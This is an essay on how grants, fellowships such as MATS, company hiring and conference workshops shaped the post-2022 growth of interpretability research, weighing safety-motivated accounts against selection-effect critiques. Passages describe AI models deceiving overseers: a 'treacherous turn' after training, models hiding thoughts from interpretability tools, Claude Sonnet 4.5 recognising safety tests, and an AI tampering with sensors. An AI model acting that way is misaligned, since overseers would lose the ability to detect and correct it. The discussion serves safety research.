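# How funders, fellowships and publication venues steered the growth of interpretability research

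## What grew after 2022, and who paid, trained, hired and published

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs, especially from the model's internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the need for this research to the way developers build neural networks, specifying how a model learns but not what it learns. Training produces a very large set of numbers, and developers cannot tell from reading them why the model gave one answer rather than another.

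Researchers have looked inside neural networks since the 1980s, and by 2018 those working on language had their own workshop. Mechanistic interpretability, a more recent branch, aims to reverse-engineer a model's internal computation, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The researcher Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in public in 2020. The term now also refers to a community that developed largely apart from the older academic one and has close ties to AI safety, the effort to prevent dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

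Interpretability research grew quickly after 2022. During those years, philanthropic funders paid for it, fellowships trained newcomers, AI companies hired researchers and conferences hosted workshops on it. It is harder to establish whether these institutions also shaped which kinds of interpretability grew, and people in the field disagree about it.

### What interpretability researchers do

Given the sequence A B A B, a language model will usually continue with A. One mechanism behind this is the induction head, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains components called attention heads, which move information from earlier points in a text to later ones. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token (a word or piece of a word) that came just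 before. The second A therefore carries the information that the previous token was B. At the final B, the induction head finds the earlier position that carries this information, the second A, and copies that A forward as the prediction. The procedure depends only on the pattern, so it can also work for names or random strings.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use the induction head both as an example of a causal explanation inside a model and to show how partial such explanations are. A full account would have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern in the input, and how it gets from attending to the right token to the final prediction.

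The two heads form a circuit, a small group of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable or replace the rest of the model and check whether the circuit still matches the full model's performance on that task.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell two groups apart, such as true and false statements. Its only input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing each example. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that some early probes appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones, which led the field to demand better baselines.

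Steering vectors change a model's behaviour directly. Researchers commonly make one by averaging the model's activations for two contrasting sets of text, such as polite and rude, and subtracting the rude average from the polite one. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model runs pushes the output towards politeness, and subtracting it does the opposite.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small additional network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept that a person can recognise. By mid-2024 they had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters, though the usefulness of the features is still disputed.

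### How much it grew

Nobody keeps a register of interpretability research, so every figure for its growth depends on the database and search terms used. The longest series comes from *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events, grants and publications in the field's history. It counts papers on the preprint server arXiv that match terms for mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. Its compiler dropped "interpretability" as a search term on its own because it matched much of general machine learning research. The count rose from 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

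Counts of accepted conference papers are smaller but follow a similar growth pattern. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 main-track papers at five large conferences and found "mechanistic interpretability" in 13 papers in 2023 and 100 in 2025. The conferences grew from 12,121 papers to 19,800 over those two years, so the term's share rose nearly fivefold. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports only 23 publications for 2024 from a search of Scopus, a database of formally published literature. The arXiv count for that year is 257.

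*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, from 2019 to mid-2026 by topic, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest subfield, with 657 papers over the whole period (by coincidence, the same as the arXiv count for 2025 alone).

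| Year | Interpretability preprints, *A genealogy of AI safety* | All AI safety preprints, same source | "Mechanistic interpretability" at five conferences, Khanbayov and Kurban | Scopus, *Unboxing the Black Box* | AI safety papers at three conferences, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | – | – | – | 26 |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | – | – | 31 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | – | 3 | 48 |
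| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 13 | 9 | 101 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 27 | 23 | 370 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 100 | – | 744 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | 999 (before NeurIPS) |

The second and third columns together show that interpretability preprints multiplied by about eight between 2022 and 2025, while AI safety preprints as a whole multiplied by about nine. By this measure, interpretability's share of machine learning research grew much larger but, surprisingly, its share of AI safety research hardly changed.

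Interpretability's share of safety research may even have shrunk. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that interpretability and closely related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The 2020 share is unreliable because it is based on only 34 safety papers, and the number of papers in the group still grew from 19 to more than 400. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also differs on the early years, with adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) as the largest area until interpretability passed it in 2023. Different classification rules may explain much of the conflict. Silva put robustness research on narrow image models in a separate class outside safety, but counted interpretability research as safety, even on toy models, if it gave general insight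 into how models work.

Such decisions about what to include can change the count more than growth over time does. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, acknowledges in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no widely accepted standard for what to include. Using its own broad definition, ETO lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author on its *AI safety* page. The three-conference count for the same years is 585 papers from all countries.

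*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) gathered 14,676 candidate papers on the interpretability of language-processing models, and a language model kept 2,009 of them as relevant for the decade to 2024. Most of the papers it kept, which include work from the older academic tradition, would never show up in a search for "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the word sometimes describes who wrote a paper rather than its method, and that academics now have financial and social reasons to adopt it. Some of the rise in keyword counts must therefore be relabelling, though nobody has measured how much.

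Unlike interpretability papers, the people working in the field have not been reliably counted. Informal tallies put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time workers in 2025, with interpretability among the largest categories, but they rest on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and guesswork. They also apply each organisation's current headcount to every year since its founding, so they cannot be used to measure growth. A reliable figure for interpretability's share of AI safety staff, in 2020 or now, would require payroll data that companies do not release.

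### The four channels

Grant-making is the most visible channel. Programme staff at a few funders make the decisions, above all at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. They sometimes publish requests for proposals that name the research they want. They see a written proposal, the applicant's past work and referees' comments, and they can fund salaries and computing power for a year or more, or decline to renew a grant. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, against 10 for the next philanthropic funder. It is unclear how much funding went to interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety* can assign only $1.04 million in itemised grants to it, but that total omits grants in categories that combine interpretability with other work. Another $326 million is classed as "field-building",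 which includes fellowships where many people learn interpretability.

The best-known fellowship is MATS, founded as the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program, which pairs new researchers with established mentors in AI safety. Programme staff choose the mentors, and each mentor chooses fellows for their own stream of places and projects. Mentors select from applications, which often include a trial task, and then watch the fellows work for weeks, so they learn far more about a person than a grant officer can. They can offer their time, a project, a co-authored paper and a reference. MATS led 48 of the safety papers in the three-conference count, more than any other organisation, though the count credits a fellowship as host even if only the acknowledgements mention it.

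At AI companies, research leads and recruiters decide whom to hire, based on public papers and code, interviews, and recommendations from people they trust, often fellowship mentors. Besides a salary, the companies can offer access to the internals of unreleased models, which outsiders rarely get. They also decide which results to publish. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers and Anthropic researchers on 51, but these counts exclude unpublished work.

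The conferences influence research by choosing papers and workshops, though they don't fund it. Their reviewers, mostly unpaid researchers, read anonymous manuscripts and help decide which to accept. The three large conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and universities and employers treat acceptance as a credential. Organisers also decide which topics get a workshop, and ICML (2026) chose 44 of 247 proposals. Mechanistic interpretability has done well at getting workshops. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third such event, puts attendance at the second, in 2025, at over 600. Workshops also choose their own reviewers, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) recruited people who had already written a paper in the field.

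A researcher can join a fellowship paid for by a funder, write a paper there that a conference accepts, and then be hired by a company. This makes it difficult to credit the funder, fellowship, conference or company alone with the outcome.

### What "steered" means

A channel steers a field if the mix of research would have been different without it. This is a much stronger claim than saying that money and output rose together. Suppose a funder supports fifty SAE projects. The grants steered the field if half of those researchers would otherwise have studied something else. If all fifty would have done the same work on university stipends, the grants made their lives easier and perhaps made the work faster, but didn't change what they studied.

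The growth may instead be explained by interest that came before the money. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 AI safety experts, who named mechanistic interpretability among the directions that most excited them. The sample was small and not representative, but if the enthusiasm was widespread, funders and mentors may have followed it. Funders and mentors also had limited reach. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the three-conference project could retrieve, 150 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. That is a lower bound, and it covers all of AI safety, not interpretability alone. Even so, most of the recent growth seems to come from researchers whom no dedicated safety institution pays or hosts. Funders and safety organisations could still have influenced these researchers indirectly, by making a topic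 fashionable or releasing free tools, and a count of acknowledgements would not capture that influence.

Interpretability's share of AI safety research seems to have held steady or fallen, so publication counts give little evidence that it crowded out other safety work. The mix of topics within interpretability, such as how much effort went to sparse autoencoders, circuits or probes for deception, could have changed a great deal without affecting that share.

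### Safety-relevant, legible and publishable

Work is safety-relevant if its success would help to detect, prevent or correct dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A project can therefore be safety-relevant even if it fails, and the researchers' motives do not determine whether it is. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) recommends mechanistic interpretability both for pure scientific understanding and for its potential to anticipate safety problems in future models, but the same analysis may serve only one of these purposes.

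Work is legible if an outsider, such as a grant officer, recruiter or reviewer, can judge its quality quickly. A clear diagram, a familiar benchmark or working code all help. Legibility and safety relevance vary independently, as some invented examples show:

| | Legible | Hard to judge quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-relevant** | A probe that flags deceptive answers, with its error rate on a public test set | A slow attempt to work out what it would take to show that a model has no hidden goals |
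| **Not safety-relevant** | A tidy circuit for a grammar rule in a small, obsolete model | Loose notes on odd neurons in the same model, with no test of any of them |

Some researchers would move the grammar circuit up a row because they think methods have to start on easy cases. Placing a project in the table takes judgement, and much of the disagreement about incentives is about where particular projects belong.

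"Publishable" is a narrower term, meaning that a given venue would accept the work under its own rules. A forum post that explains a new idea well, with a few suggestive experiments, can be legible to a grant officer who knows the author's record and can read the comments. The same post would probably fail at a conference, where reviewers see neither the author's name nor the comments and expect comparisons with earlier methods. Workshops fall in between. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) hid authors' names from reviewers, as the main conferences do, but welcomed position pieces and "distillations", clearer explanations of ideas that others had explained badly. Its papers were non-archival, meaning that authors could still submit them to a full conference later. A dense theoretical paper, on the other hand, may satisfy expert reviewers but mean nothing to a recruiter,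 although once a conference accepts it, the recruiter can at least see the conference's name on a CV.

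## The case that interpretability grew because it bears on safety

Several of the people who funded, taught and hired interpretability researchers say the field grew because they feared that AI systems would become dangerous and thought that looking inside the systems would help. Chris Olah set out this reasoning in 2021 in the interpretability section he wrote for Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

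### The failures nobody thinks to test for

In *Interpretability*, Olah separated the safety problems that developers can anticipate from those they can't. If developers expect a model to give out dangerous instructions, they can test for this and use human feedback to train the behaviour away. They can't do this for a failure that nobody thought to look for.

Developers may fail to fix even a problem they anticipate. A model can behave well on data like its training data and fail elsewhere. In the extreme case, called a "treacherous turn", the model understands how its training works, behaves well for that reason, and pursues other goals once training is over. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model, because it would give the same answers as a trustworthy one.

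Software engineers also face faults they did not foresee, and they don't rely on testing alone. They write code carefully, review one another's work and sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what it should. These methods require code that people can read. Olah compared a network's parameters, the numbers set during training, to the low-level instructions of a compiled program. If researchers could translate those parameters into algorithms that a person can follow, auditors could find faults that tests had missed.

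His evidence that this might work came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers found neurons in it that responded to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other sensitive attributes. One neuron associated with LGBT themes made the phrase "I feel accepted" more likely. The example is modest, since people already worried about bias in AI. But they had mostly focused on race and gender, and might not have thought to test for these other attributes.

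Developers can test a model in only some of the situations it could face. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that people most want safety research to show that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing X in any situation. His best guess was that this would require showing that the model contains no features that could take part in deliberately doing X. He called this a "spiritual North Star" and said the field was nowhere near it.

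The safety argument for interpretability predates the grant call. Hubinger (2019) paraphrased Olah's version of it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, when Olah led a team at OpenAI. The benefit Olah ranked highest was a "mulligan", or second chance. Developers would inspect a model before release, and if it had learned the wrong thing, they would discard it and try again. His team measured its progress with an "auditing game", which tested whether a researcher could find a fault in a network without knowing what to look for. One researcher altered the network, for example so that it labelled any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another then had to work out the change from the network's internals, without seeing any of its mistakes.

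### Warning shots and a race

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, responded to the grant call in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He said he was not an expert on interpretability but cared about alignment. Above all, he wanted researchers to have a warning if a model was behaving well only because people were watching. With a reasonably complete account of how the model was thinking, they could see this before it did any harm. He called such a warning a start, though people might still fail to act on it.

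He had also noticed that interpretability often appeared in other people's plans for safe AI. Developers might use it to search for cases where a model would misbehave, to keep a model from developing deceptive intentions, or to learn what a model knows so they can judge its answers. Because nobody knew which of these plans would work, a tool that many of them required was more attractive.

Christiano was much more optimistic than he had been four years earlier, and he gave Olah much of the credit. He was most excited by work on curve detectors, neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved lines. Switching these neurons off cut the network's accuracy by 3.3%. When researchers replaced them with a curve-detecting algorithm they had written themselves, the network recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Writing a replacement that works is a much harder test of understanding than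 giving a plausible description. But he thought the result could be noise because the sample was small, and that curves might be among the easiest things to explain. Switching neurons off might also do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half the loss.

By 2025 the argument had become more urgent. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Developers would have to avoid training models to do well on the scan, because a good result would then no longer be independent evidence. He also thought that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger, which he believed nobody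 yet had.

Dario Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan of AI models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the scan might come too late. He therefore called for many more interpretability researchers and for controls on chip exports to China, which might give researchers another year or two. Anthropic also set a nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

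At the time, Amodei doubted that companies could slow AI development. By September 2026 he was arguing for a slower pace, in an essay that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls a real reversal. A deadline is a reason to hurry all safety research, whether or not a slowdown is possible. It is a reason to favour interpretability over other methods only if interpretability can deliver something in time that they can't.

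### A portfolio of bets

MATS organisers Drew, Kidd and colleagues wrote in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that they aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that might still contribute to safety if some of the bets failed. They thought the value of another mentor depended on which others they had already chosen, because research agendas can complement one another. They asked how far each agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could lead to a new approach if the field needed one. They also worried about steering the field by accident, since they had about 60 places and estimated there were only about 500 technical researchers in AI safety.

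The host of The Cognitive Revolution reached a similar conclusion in his 2026 interview with Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said well-informed people disagree so much about the near future of AI that pursuing a range of research directions is the only position anyone can defend with confidence.

Disagreement is a good reason to support several research directions, but it doesn't determine how much support each should get. At the end of that winter's programme, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. The organisers decided this was too much and planned to move places towards evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and methods for supervising and containing models.

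The correction supports the organisers' account of their motives, because people who were only following fashion would have had little reason to make it. It also means that they had not been supporting the mix of research they thought best for safety. Demand probably explains part of this mismatch, since they noted that would-be fellows and mentors were still strongly interested in mechanistic interpretability.

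### Why quick, cheap experiments count as a merit

Interpretability experiments are often quick and cheap, which some critics blame for drawing researchers to the wrong problems. Those who hold the safety view see this as an advantage, because newcomers can find out that they are wrong. For example, a student who believes that a certain attention head copies names can predict which outputs will change when she disables it, test the prediction on a small public model that afternoon, and find that those outputs stay the same. Someone with a theory about AI systems that don't exist yet may wait years to learn that it is wrong.

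Olah explained the advantage by comparing neural network research with neuroscience. A researcher can record every neuron in a network for as many inputs as she likes, knows the strength of every connection, and can give a colleague an identical copy to check. In the grant call, Olah recommended studying new circuits as a starter project because it reliably produces a fairly interesting result. He also thought it taught researchers to tie their claims to circuits, which was a check on what he saw as a major risk in interpretability, that researchers would describe things that did not match what was going on in the model.

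Low computing costs allowed more people to do interpretability research. In Hubinger's account, Olah expected the field to attract researchers who could not afford to train large models, and to offer them many easy early discoveries. Amodei made much the same appeal to academics six years later.

Some sceptics value simple feedback as highly as the enthusiasts do, but disagree with them about what it should measure. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the critical side argued that a field is healthier when people can evaluate its work in simple ways, and concluded that researchers should choose projects with an immediate use. The student can learn from her afternoon experiment that the head does not copy names, but not whether knowing this would help anyone catch a dangerous model.

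### Reading a program that nobody wrote

The comparison with software is the most doubtful step in Olah's argument. People write source code in named, separate pieces, partly so that other people can read it. In his 2023 talk, Olah acknowledged that a neural network never had source code, because training goes straight from an objective to a finished set of parameters. Researchers therefore have no original code to recover and have to hope that a readable version is possible. In *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, stated this hope as the field's core hypothesis, that "models learn human-comprehensible algorithms", even though training doesn't reward making those algorithms legible. The hypothesis is empirical, and it could hold for some parts of a model and fail for others.

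Work on image models supported the idea that neural networks can be reverse-engineered. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a neuron that responds to cars receives strong input from a wheel detector at the bottom of its field of view and a window detector at the top, which roughly matches how a car looks. In 2021 Olah estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of this network's neurons. He added that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, and that the largest circuit anyone had worked out had about 50,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model.

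The main obstacle is that some neurons respond to several unrelated features, which sparse autoencoders were later meant to separate. In Olah's example, an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron will conclude that the model is biased, but can conclude very little if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah had argued that interpretability would rule out the sudden appearance of unknown behaviours, but he warned in 2023 that they could still appear suddenly unless researchers understood superposition.

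Amodei reported that Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By that estimate, the list was at most about 3% complete. An auditor can still use a partial list to detect that something is wrong, but the list can't support Olah's statement about every situation, because the relevant feature may be missing from it.

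Interpretability tools are harder to rely on when a model is deceptive. Hubinger limited the "mulligan" to cases where the model is not actively trying to fool the tools, which excludes the treacherous turn. Christiano expected that training a model not to show certain thoughts would teach it to hide them. Without that training, he thought, a model would find it extremely hard to hide its thoughts, and careful observers would probably notice the attempt.

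More recent evidence has strengthened the earlier part of the argument, about the limits of testing. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release safety tests as tests, so a misaligned model might behave well just to pass them. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves developers less to check from the outside. The need to look inside models is therefore clearer than it was in 2021, but confidence that anyone will fully understand a model's internals has fallen. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety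 problems directly.

### From the first grants to a large field

When only a few people worked on reverse-engineering, a grant could help show whether it was possible at all. Olah hoped that a full account of even one modern network would make society much more willing to invest. This supports funding the work in stages and deciding after each one whether to continue. Christiano said that if researchers had explained many small circuits, and the work was neither getting easier nor teaching them anything general, he would want them to concentrate on scale instead. By 2025 the field was many times larger, and funders had to ask how much one more interpretability project would add compared with one more in a neglected part of AI safety, a question the 2021 argument does not answer.

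The safety argument also can't explain the timing of the growth, since Olah was already making it in 2019. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a technical breakthrough in 2023, followed by optimism and tens of millions of dollars, and then confusion in 2024 and 2025 as the new methods disappointed. People who hold the safety view can fairly reply that a breakthrough improves the odds of success, so money should follow it. By the same logic, disappointment should have slowed the field, yet the number of preprints more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Delay may explain some of this increase, because people finish projects they began when they were more hopeful.

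Nanda's own estimate of the stakes has changed. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarised the change as going from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". The two estimates could have the same expected value and still justify fields of different sizes. If success would solve most of the safety problem, it can make sense to add researchers even when success is unlikely. If interpretability is one useful tool among several, each extra researcher probably adds less than the last, and at some point the next one would do more good working on another tool.

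### Motive and result

There is good evidence that the safety motive was sincere. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda said it would be "so embarrassing" if AI killed everyone when people could have interpreted it but had not tried hard enough. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in 2025, Amodei cited Anthropic's early investment in the field as proof of its commitment to safety, and presented it as work without commercial value. But he had an interest in describing his company that way, and in an essay that year he told competitors that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage.

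Olah, who helped start the field, also had mixed motives. He told his audience in 2023 that he was most moved, emotionally, by the belief that neural networks are full of beautiful structure. A researcher can enter a field because of safety and then choose problems for their beauty, so sincere concern for safety may explain why people joined the field but not which projects they chose.

A sincere concern for safety does not guarantee useful results. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully. Over the past year it has moved towards work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude and other AI systems have recently misbehaved in ways the company needs to investigate. A team that cares about safety would be expected to respond in this way, but the change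 also suggests that the team no longer considers its earlier programme the best route to near-term safety benefits. Many newcomers took that programme as their model in the years when the field was growing fastest.

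## The case that the system rewarded work that was easy to show

A field can fill up with one kind of research even if everyone in it is sincere about safety. If funders, mentors and employers keep the researchers who have something to show, then problems that quickly produce something to show will take up a growing share of the field. This is a selection effect, in which the mix of work changes because of who stays, without anyone changing their mind.

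In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, mainly blamed selection effects for what he saw as the failure of alignment research as a whole. He compared the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even about things people can't check. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, but she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into technical work on governance. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. In the same time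 he gets some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him.

Nobody in this story behaves badly. Alice is honest about being stuck, and if she had carried on, a funder who saw no results could reasonably have stopped paying her. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether his work makes humanity safer. Over many researchers and funding rounds, the field drifts towards easy problems, whether or not they are the important ones.

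Wentworth thought selection was only part of the explanation, because newcomers also seemed to avoid hard problems from the start. His third character, Carol, is studying the same problem as Alice when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst case, nobody would ever see that anything was wrong. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. She may tell herself that the easier version is a useful step. More often, Wentworth thought, people like Carol don't ask whether the easier work is useful, because their friends treat it as useful.

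A longer grant might have kept Alice on her problem, but it would do little for Carol, who never starts. Wentworth's own remedy was for people like Carol. He wanted the field to recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience could often see how to start on the hard problems. He also wanted the field to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

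Wentworth's examples are stories, and he offered no data on how many Alices or Carols there are. He also assumed that most of the field was working on the wrong problems, because arguing the point properly would have taken hundreds of pages. Commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* supplied some anecdotes. One doubted that Carol existed, because people in the field earn respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier, researchers had said more or less openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third thought that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should, and said they would have stopped sooner themselves if short grants hadn't required visible progress. This commenter still thought one good paper was worth having, because it shows that a newcomer can do research.

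### How small differences add up

An example with invented numbers shows how strong a selection effect can be. Suppose 100 researchers start in each of two directions, A and B. In every funding round, each researcher in A has an 80% chance of renewal, and each in B has a 40% chance. Anyone not renewed leaves the field.

| Rounds completed | Researchers in A | Researchers in B | A's share of the field |
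|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 51 | 6 | 89% |
| 4 | 41 | 3 | 94% |

After *n* rounds, 100 × 0.8ⁿ researchers remain in direction A and 100 × 0.4ⁿ in direction B, so the ratio of A to B doubles every round. After four rounds it is 16 to 1, and 94% of the remaining researchers work on A, although nobody has changed their mind about which direction is better.

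The example leaves out newcomers, so the field shrinks from 200 people to about 44, whereas interpretability grew. If 100 newcomers join each direction after every round, direction A holds only 67% of the field after four rounds, and its share never passes 75%. But newcomers may follow the people who are already there, perhaps because those people are the available mentors. Renewal decisions have their full effect only if newcomers divide between A and B in the same proportions as the survivors, in which case A's share reaches 94% as before, even in a fast-growing field.

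The same table could describe a success if researchers in A win renewal twice as often because their ideas work twice as often. The field would then be learning from its failures, as medicine does when it abandons drugs that fail in trials. Wentworth acknowledged that under his selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

### Does the argument apply to interpretability?

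Interpretability seems like something Bob would choose, because it offered the dependable starter projects that Olah had recommended. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety courses, commented on *The Field of AI Alignment* that Wentworth had described the same failure Segerie had already seen in the rush of newcomers into interpretability.

Wentworth was more lenient. He largely agreed with a commenter who argued that interpretability might grow into a real solution. He thought that 90% of the work was poor, usually because it went after easy targets, but that the selection pressures on the field "don't seem too bad". He would have called interpretability plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment if there were about ten times as much time left as he expected. His model is a reason to look for selection effects in interpretability, but he did not consider the field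 a clear case of them.

### A narrow community without benchmarks

Almost two years earlier, Stephen Casper, then a researcher at MIT, had criticised the field more directly. In *EIS V* (2023), he argued that people who came to interpretability through AI safety formed a small, closely connected community with a few favourite methods. He and his colleagues had written a survey that divided interpretability work into 21 subsections. The community had produced a significant part of the work in only four of them, and only one was about circuits, arguably the community's most popular and influential approach.

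The survey shows that the community was narrow, but not that it had chosen badly. A subsection doesn't measure how useful a method is, and the other 20 topics might have been less relevant to safety. Casper had better evidence about work that the community had overlooked. Most of the safety community only studied models after training and didn't build them to be easier to understand from the start, though the two approaches almost always combine well and many of the methods for building clearer models are simple to use.

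Simple and promising projects were going undone, so this example doesn't fit the idea that researchers chose whatever was easy. Casper suspected that the habits of the field's founders had persisted in a small community. He also blamed a lack of benchmarks, standard tests that would show which tools worked best. Without them, researchers had little incentive to combine existing methods just to get better results.

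Wentworth feared that funders would reward whatever was easy to measure. Casper had nearly the opposite concern and wanted more measurement, because a persuasive picture of a circuit could win admiration without anyone checking whether it helped an engineer fix a model. Both could be right if the field had few tests of usefulness and rewarded work that was easy to admire.

Casper's readers objected most to his dismissal of toy problems, the small, artificial tasks on which researchers often study circuits. One pointed out that in many cases in science, work on toy problems led to theories that solved real ones. Casper agreed, but said that toy work should eventually lead to tools that can compete with other methods, and that he saw no clear trend in this direction after six years of work on circuits. On the podcast AXRP (2023), he asked for a mixture of basic science and engineering, and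 thought the balance was wrong. He argued that if powerful AI systems might arrive soon, many more people should be working on tools that engineers can use.

The community later became less closed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several safety organisations and universities. Casper, one of the field's most persistent critics, helped write this list of its unsolved problems, though shared authorship doesn't prove that the choice of methods became broader.

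### The newcomers' favourite

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, asked how interpretability was supposed to reduce the danger from AI, and found most of the answers weak. Nanda had listed 20 ways it might do so, and Segerie's main objection was that for nearly all of them, some other method would probably work better. He thought that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, its researchers would most likely have found this through ordinary prompting.

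He was also unimpressed by the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a violent system or to one that spots weapons in luggage. Danger usually comes from how abilities combine, so a complete list of harmless-looking parts would not make a model safe. Interpretability had also done little to predict what models would do. For example, researchers saw the sudden improvement in copying that accompanies induction heads by measuring performance during training, and then used interpretability to help explain it.

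Segerie warned that he had deliberately overstated his claims to provoke discussion, but his evidence about newcomers was more concrete. At the end of a June 2023 course run by ARENA, a training programme for AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons attracted 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons, and interpretability streams were among the hardest to get into at MATS. Segerie admitted that he had once been drawn to interpretability himself by asking how he could reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and that he had since steered too many students towards it.

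These figures show what newcomers wanted to do before any funder had decided whether to renew them. They fit Carol's story better than Alice and Bob's, but they may fit neither, since a course project has to be finished quickly and a topic that suits beginners will be popular even if most of them later move on. Segerie valued interpretability as a way to attract technical people to AI safety, though he thought most of them should then do something else. He was less sure that senior researchers were doing too much of it.

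Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, conceded in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he still had no success story to offer on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed this from its behaviour. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found the causes and fixed the problem without identifying any circuit. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expected such testing to become inadequate as the stakes rose.

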